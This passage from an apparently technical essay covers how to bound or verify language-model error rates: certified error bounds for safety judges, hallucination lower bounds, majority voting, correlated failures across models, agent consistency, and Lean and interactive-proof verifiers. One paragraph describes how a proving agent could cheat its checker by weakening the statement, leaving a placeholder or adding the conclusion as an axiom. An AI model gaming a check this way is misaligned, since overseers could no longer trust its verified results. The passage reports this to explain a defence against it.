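An operator therefore has to give up some accuracy to get a certificate. On Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a measured error rate of 8.7% with an ordinary adaptor and 16.8% with the certified one, whose guarantee was an error rate of at most 36.7%. Separate test data would give a better guarantee here. Lamb and colleagues measured the 8.7% on 196 examples not used in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is then at most about 20% at 95% confidence, even allowing for their use of the same examples to choose the best of six versions.

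Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. The certificates were tighter when they set aside only a small part of the training examples. Held-out data gave tighter bounds once they set aside about 10% of the examples on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three points of each other. The certificates are most useful when labels are so scarce that setting aside even 80 examples would hurt training.

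They also certified limits on the error in the judges' stated probabilities, measured as the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives to a label and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The certified limits on BeaverTails are lower, between 0.129 and 0.160. On Egida they are between 0.307 and 0.337, so a judge's probabilities there could still be worse than a constant 50%.

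The guarantee holds only if the decoding program does not depend on the training examples. The program includes the original weights, so the bound would fail if the judge's developers had already trained it on the same public collection. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the cases the judge will meet. They say that changing the prompts, the model that writes the responses or that model's settings produces a different distribution and requires a new certificate. Getting one for an existing adaptor means running the judge once over newly labelled examples.

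Egida shows how narrow this condition is. The certificate covers the mixture of ten models that wrote the responses, and Lamb and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to any one model alone. If each model had written a tenth of the responses, a judge with an overall error rate of 36% could be wrong about every response from three of the models.

Even for the right distribution, the certificate bounds only the judge's overall error rate. If unsafe responses are rare, a judge could miss all of them and still have a low error rate, so an operator who cares mainly about missed cases needs a separate bound on how often the judge misses them.

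### Why some false statements are unavoidable

Learning theory can also set lower bounds on error rates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that for some models, at least a certain share of statements must be hallucinations, which are false but plausible, even if everything in the training data is true. The proof applies to facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch.

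A sample of ten birthday statements from a large body of text might include five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and two from obituaries of different people who each appear only once. The share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20%, is a standard estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone missing from the sample. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

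Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability make up that share of ordinary text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for each person 364 dates are wrong and only one is right, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

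Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this result from a more general one, which compares producing valid statements with recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The recognition task is a quiz in which half the statements come from the distribution of the training text, all of it valid, and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The two error rates are then related as follows:

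err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_quiz is the share of quiz answers it gets wrong. The symbol δ now stands for miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold 1/|E| and how often training text does.

The proof is short. Twice the quiz error equals the share of E above the threshold plus the share of training text below it.

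1. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|. The share of E above the threshold is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of these errors.
2. Training text falls below the threshold at most δ more often than the model's own output does. The model's output below the threshold consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.
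3. Adding the two parts gives 2 × err_quiz ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality above.

For people whose birthdays a model has never seen, |V|/|E| is 1/364. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates. Each statement's probability is then below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and gets half the quiz wrong, and δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The true rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.73%.

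Kalai and colleagues then extend the result on facts that appear once to questions and answers, and allow the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, any training method that uses N examples gives a model with

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). Their illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem approaches that figure only for large N, as the table shows for s = 20% and δ = 0.

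| Training examples N | Third term | Error rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | vacuous |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

For large N, the limit is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues show that some method produces a calibrated model with an error rate only slightly above s, or at most 20.1% in the last row.

Unlike the certificates for judges, these limits require no record of the model's own answers once δ is known to be small. But they can't guarantee a low error rate, because a model can err far more often than the minimum. Weak models do so even on facts that follow a clear rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses each word from the previous two. It cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the previous two words are "out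 of" whether the sentence begins with "She" or "He". If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

### What the lower limits assume

The limits on arbitrary facts apply to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Training on prediction tends to make δ small. If δ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling the rest would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached an optimum. Developers then usually train the model further to give helpful answers, and nothing in this later stage keeps δ small. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before the later training and less well calibrated after it. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

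The limits are also hard to calculate for a real model. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, note that miscalibration in the original theorem depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown. When they tried to fit the relationship as an exact equation, the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they rely on the relationship only for the direction of the effects. The δ in the later theorem is easier to estimate because it only requires comparing training text with the model's output at one threshold, but setting that threshold still requires counting the possible errors.

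The original theorem also assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker version, in which the probability that an unseen statement is true may differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. Many facts fall outside even this version because they are not arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, or to invent the titles of articles mentioned many times in its training data. Models have done both, so those errors must have other causes.

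The most important way for a model to avoid these limits is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its δ is large because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in the training text, so the inequality still holds but no longer implies any errors. They argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

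If only false statements count as failures, a model can avoid failure entirely by declining to answer. But if a user needs to know someone's birthday, "I don't know" is also a failure, and calibration no longer matters. When 20% of questions are about arbitrary facts missing from the training data, a model that cannot look them up will fail to answer almost all of those questions correctly, however its developers train it.

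## Whether repeating and voting drives errors down

Each extra round of the Miller–Rabin primality test, with its own random base, divides the upper bound on the error probability by four. An operator can also ask a language model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. But Miller–Rabin needs only one base to prove that a number is composite, even if all the other bases tried fail to show it. No single answer from a model is proof, so self-consistency works only if the right answer is the most common one.

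### The error rate of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p, independently each time. The operator keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, there must have been w + k right votes, and that sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and

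error of the vote = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If the model is right 90% of the time, a single answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Repeating the question until one answer leads by two votes cuts the error to 1.2%, and a lead of three cuts it to 0.14%. A model that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of ten to bring its error down to 1.7%. At 50%, voting doesn't change the error rate, and at 40%, voting until one answer leads by ten gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

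*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for each move separately, giving it a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. An answer won when it led by three votes. The system completed all the moves without an error.

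The formula shows why a lead of three was enough. The table uses an assumed error rate of one move in 1,000, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short responses.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The one-in-a-billion figure depends on a measurement, so it is not an a priori bound. Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on a random sample of moves before choosing the lead, and the calculation assumes that this accuracy applies to every move. That assumption suits the puzzle well, because all the moves follow one strategy and each has exactly one right answer.

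### Where a vote stops helping

The formula takes the model's accuracy on a single question, but a test usually gives an average over many questions. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 98% of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining 2%, and each question has two possible answers. Its average failure rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 70% = 6.3%. The last column of the table shows what the formula would predict from the average accuracy of 93.7%.

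| Lead required | Error on the 98% | Error on the 2% | Actual failure rate | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 84.5% | 1.96% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 92.7% | 1.87% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 98.6% | 1.97% | 0.00014% |
| 10 | practically zero | 99.98% | 2.00% | practically zero |

Voting removes nearly all the errors on most questions but makes the model wrong almost every time on the rest. The failure rate therefore settles at 2%, and it is slightly higher with a lead of ten votes than with a lead of three. At a lead of ten, the failure rate predicted from the average is about ten billion times too low.

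The answers to each question in this example are independent, like the bases in a primality test. But the model has no guarantee that holds for every question, as Rabin's theorem does for every composite. A vote would be equally dependable only if the right answer were the more probable one on every question, and high average accuracy doesn't show that.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10% and the right one wins. If the other 70% all goes to one wrong answer, the right one loses. With enough answers, a vote therefore fails on exactly the questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling and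 reports that the vote settles within a few dozen answers. Sampling more answers after that keeps raising the chance that at least one is right, but this only helps an operator who has some way to recognize the right answer.

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 answers hurt small models on most hard science problems. Average accuracy can still rise if the gains on the other problems are larger. The study also tested two methods that used only a few answers to decide which problems to put to a vote, and neither prevented the harm.

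Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off without changing the weights and collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect, all ten would come out this way about once in 1,000 times. Reasoning hurt voting less than this suggests, because it also cut by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems on which a vote could change the result.

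Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to confident answers would beat a plain majority vote. It did not do so reliably in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The probability that a model assigns to its answer, a common measure of confidence, tended to be higher for right answers when reasoning was off and for wrong answers when it was on.

Even in the Towers of Hanoi, some moves were harder for the model than others. In an early trial on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting. If all moves were equally hard, the first two answers would both be wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. About one in ten answers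 longer than 700 tokens was wrong, so the final system discarded any answer that passed 750 tokens or broke the required format, which removed some but not all of the repeated errors.

Repeating a question is also a poor way to measure a model's failure rate. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey research, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

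Here n is the number of answers to one question, and ρ is the correlation between two of them being right. The effective number of independent answers never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n gets. For the imaginary model above, ρ is about 0.14, so a thousand answers to one question estimate the model's average accuracy about as precisely as one answer to each of seven questions.

### Programs and models that fail together

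An operator could instead ask several different models the question, hoping they make different mistakes. Software engineers have tried the same approach since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output is used. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, two or more fail on only about three inputs in a million.

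The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

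Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed by then occurred at both.

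Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and said that a vote among more programs might still reach the required reliability. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

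In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They had 23 models, run through five coding tools, write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Programs in different languages and from different companies' tools also shared failures. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification. That specification came from the 1986 experiment, and Knight and Leveson had not blamed it for the shared faults they described.

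Voting still reduced failures by about two-thirds. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide. A single program failed 387 times per million tests on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. If the errors had been independent, voting would have removed nearly all the failures. The 115 joint failures expected in that case come to about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 pairs of programs. A group of three contains three pairs, so the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times.

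*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across many more models. It used answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
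| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because models that all gave the right answer would all be marked wrong. But if the pattern is real, better models will gain less from voting together than their accuracy suggests.

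Shared errors also distort measurements when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as answer keys and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Each grader scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

Disagreement can prove that a model errs even when nobody knows the right answer. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate of models that write programs. Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task, independently of each other, and both run on an input drawn at random. Let E be the probability that one such program gives a wrong output, and let I, the incoherence, be the probability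 that the two outputs differ. Then

I ≤ 2 × E

If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong, and the probability that at least one is wrong is at most twice the error rate E. So if the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error rate is at least 5%. The argument requires each input to have only one correct output, so it wouldn't work for a task such as writing a poem, where two different results can both be acceptable.

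The inequality gives no upper limit on the error rate E. If a model writes the same wrong program every time, I is 0 and E can be 100%. More testing can show that I is small, but E could still have any value.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, which ran on 1,000 generated inputs.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
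|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Average error rate | 30% | 11% |
| Share of tasks with errors where the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error rate where all ten programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

Agreement is therefore some evidence that a program is right, but on MBPP almost a fifth of the outputs were wrong even when the model's ten programs agreed on everything. With GPT-4o on MBPP, writing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate only from 72% to 81%, while the cost rose from $9 to $44.

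The method detects fewer errors when the model varies less. Operators can set a model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the detection rate on MBPP from 81% to 54%. At a low temperature, a model looks more dependable to anyone who judges it by its consistency, but the test misses more of its errors.

Disagreement is more useful for comparing models than for bounding their failure rates. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks on which their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share on which they made errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Ranking models by disagreement doesn't require an answer key, although checking that ranking against their errors required one.

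### How consistent current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how dependably models solve problems that most people find easy. Its benchmark, mainly from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

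The researchers scored 18 models in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of single attempts that succeed. For each group of related prompts, a lenient score requires one success in four attempts, and a strict score requires four out of four. The five best models had these results:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Single attempts | 96–98% |
| At least one success in four | 100% |
| Four successes in four | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

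The difference between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least. No group was entirely beyond the best models, so a vote might correct some of their errors. But one success in four doesn't show that it would, because the other three answers could have agreed on a wrong one. About 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that depend on seeing an image correctly, and more reasoning time helped much less on those tasks than on text.

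These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five leading models failed on it at least once in four attempts. They also chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd. A model that fails 3% of the time on these prompts could fail much less often on the easy questions people ordinarily ask.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as a web browser or a database. They were given 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks,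 but an earlier check found errors in 24 of them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, and average the scores over tasks.

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The consistency score doesn't measure accuracy, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. An overall reliability score, which also covers reworded instructions, tool faults and the agents' confidence, rose only a little over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely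 on GAIA.

Much of the variation between attempts did not come from deliberate randomness. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which makes a model always pick its most probable token. Outcomes still varied because rounding errors depend on factors such as how busy the server is. Rewording a task without changing its meaning also changed many models' results, but most models handled simulated tool failures well.

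Voting can correct inconsistent failures, but it doesn't help an agent that always fails in the same way. It is also harder to arrange for actions than for answers. An airline can't issue a refund five times and then keep the most common outcome. At every step that has consequences, it would have to collect proposed actions first and then take only the most common one.

### Whether errors compound over long tasks

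Repetition can also make failure more likely. If each step of a task fails independently with probability e, and no later step repairs a failure, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1% per step, the probability of success is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. By this argument, even a small error rate rules out long tasks.

Results on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle fit the argument. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which leading models had to produce the whole solution themselves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero as the number of disks grew.

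In many tasks, however, an agent can correct its errors. An agent that writes a program can run it, see it crash and fix the mistake, so the error doesn't carry over into later steps. The error rate e may also differ from one task to another, in which case using its average in (1 − e)^n gives the wrong answer for the same reason that the voting formula did.

Measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, allow a rough check. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to a given level. If the error rate per minute were constant, a model with a 50% time horizon of h would complete a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to 80% gives t = 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

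On its original suite of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09 instead of 0.32.

| | Constant error rate | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Success on 27-minute tasks | 94% | 80% |

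Claude Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks about three times as often as a constant error rate would predict from its 50% horizon. As task length increased from 27 minutes to almost five hours, its success rate fell more slowly than a constant error rate implies.

A mixture of tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose the model never fails on half the tasks, and on the other half has a constant error rate that reduces its success to 60% at 27 minutes. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes. At 289 minutes it fails on nearly all of the second half, so the overall rate is 50%. This matches both of METR's figures, but so would many other mixtures, and no real model is perfect on half of all tasks. The two horizons cast doubt on a single constant error rate for all tasks, but we can't tell from them what should replace it.

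Voting on every step, as Meyerson and colleagues did, is one way to stop errors from compounding, and it works best when the steps are small. If each request had covered 1,000 moves at an error rate of 1% per move, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would have been entirely correct, and two answers would almost never have matched. With one move per request, the lead in votes that an answer needs, for a given chance of completing the whole task without error, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At an error rate of one in 1,000, increasing the required lead by one vote allows a task about 1,000 times as long.

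But when the most common answer to a step is wrong, requiring a larger lead makes the vote more likely to fail, so a long task is likely to succeed only if it has almost no such steps. For a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, they would have to make up fewer than one in 20 million steps. A random sample of 10,000 moves is far too small to show that they are this rare.

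## Checking each answer with a trusted verifier

An operator who can check whether an answer is right doesn't need a vote. If the task is to write 221 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, a program can pass on the model's answer only if both numbers are smaller than 221 and their product is 221. A poor model will then return fewer answers, but the program will never pass on a wrong one.

A verifier is a program that checks an output by fixed rules, regardless of what produced it. Its soundness error, s, is the highest probability with which it accepts something false. Since s doesn't depend on the model's weights or training, a proof about the verifier covers every model, including future ones. This guarantee applies to the answers that pass, and doesn't establish how often a model will produce one.

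### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Lean, statements and proofs are written in a formal language, and each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small core program, the kernel, checks the steps. If the rules are consistent, a false statement has no valid proof, so a correct kernel rejects every attempted proof of it. The soundness error is then zero over any number of attempts, so an operator can let a model try as often as the budget allows.

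*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that uses this freedom. It runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model, without extra training, as a team of agents that try different proof strategies at once. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. For each statement, the system looks for either a proof or a refutation, which is a proof that the statement is false.

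| Collection | Statements or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 672 | 669 proved |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 | 6 proved |
| NTP4VC (conditions from industrial software) | 600 | 597 proved or refuted |
| VERINA (small programs) | 189 | 189 proved or refuted |
| AEGIS (translated programs, a new and harder set) | 2,000 | 1,054 proved within 30 minutes each |

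On the three Putnam problems that EasyProver did not prove, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. The researchers also asked for false statements, which a prover can only refute, so not all of the other 946 statements in the last row are missing answers.

An agent that can edit the proof file can cheat by weakening the statement, leaving a gap marked with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or adding the conclusion as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. EasyProver therefore freezes the statement before the search begins. A separate program then checks the finished file for gaps and for axioms that aren't on an approved list. Ganguly and colleagues say the guarantee depends on the frozen statement, the permitted axioms and the kernel.

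In October 2026, OpenAI published a large body of mathematics that had been only partly checked this way. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. For an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

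A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

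It is unclear from press coverage whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Such a proof would have shown that the formal statement was true, even if the written argument contained a slip. The withdrawals show that at least 3 of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were wrong, but they set no upper limit, because other errors may not have been found yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part of the collection that has no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and said that only one had been checked in Lean.

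### Proof by questioning

Lean's kernel checks a finished proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks the prover randomly chosen questions, which lets it check some claims that have no known short written proof.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, illustrate this with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Someone who wants to prove that two graphs are the same can write down the renaming. Nobody knows a general certificate of that kind for two graphs that are different, but a verifier can test the claim by asking questions:

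1. Secretly pick one of the two graphs at random.
2. Shuffle the names of its points and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask which of the two graphs it came from.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and reject the claim at the first wrong reply.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so any prover is right only half the time. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore passes all 23 rounds with probability 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million.

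As in the Miller–Rabin test, this bound holds for every input and every opponent, as long as the prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices. A prover that could predict them could name the right graph every time.

If the soundness error is above zero, the chance of accepting at least one false claim grows with repeated attempts. Suppose a model submits a million false claims, each of which passes with probability 2⁻²³. The chance that at least one passes is about 11%. Seven more rounds of questions per claim bring this below 0.1%.

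As with primality testing, the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many of the model's claims are true. If 60% of the claims are true and pass, and the rest are false, at most about one accepted claim in 12 million is false. If only one claim in ten million is true, more than half of the accepted claims could be false.

Interactive proofs exist for a very wide class of problems. Shu and colleagues cite Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, which covers every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input's length.

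### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use interactive proofs to define a self-proving model. Their basic definition concerns tasks where each question x has exactly one right answer. The verifier for such a task must have two properties:

- Completeness: some prover can convince the verifier of the right answer to every question.
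- Soundness: for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above s.

A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn from a stated distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β. Since at most a share s of questions can end with an accepted wrong answer, the model is right with probability at least β − s, and therefore

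failure rate ≤ 1 − β + s

The value of s comes from a theorem that covers all questions. Amit and colleagues estimate β by testing, because it is an average over the questions people ask.

Their experiment used a transformer with 6.3 million weights, which had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers of up to 10,000. Along with its answer y, the model had to supply whole numbers a and b such that

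a × x₁ + b × x₂ = y

where x₁ and x₂ are the two given numbers. If y divides both of them and the equation holds, y must be the right answer. Every common divisor of x₁ and x₂ divides the left side, so it also divides y and can't be larger than y. For 221 and 85, the answer is 17, and 2 and −5 prove it, because 2 × 221 − 5 × 85 = 17. A wrong answer has no such proof, so s is zero.

Amit and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 1,000 new pairs. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

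| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof | Right answer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| The same, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

In the second row, a user who accepts only proven answers must discard 38.5% of the answers even though they are correct. In the practice stage, the model wrote its own proofs, and training reinforced those that the verifier accepted. This helped but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. Showing the model the first few steps of the calculation that leads to a and b worked best. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they were not merely copying those steps.

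A user of the best version gets a proved answer for about 96% of pairs and nothing usable for the rest. The 96% is an estimate for pairs drawn the same way as the test pairs, and the rate could be much lower for other pairs. But no change in the inputs can make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

A neural network isn't needed to find greatest common divisors, because Euclid's algorithm does it quickly and without error. The approach is useful where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Otherwise, as Amit and colleagues point out, the verifier could compute the answer itself. Their method also requires training a separate model for each task.

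Shu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can act as provers without special training. Their benchmark has 100 cases from 15 types of problem, and the soundness error is at most 2⁻²³ in each. The table gives averages over three runs for two of OpenAI's models.

| Type of case | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit one written certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
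| Answer several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Use Lean or similar tools | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

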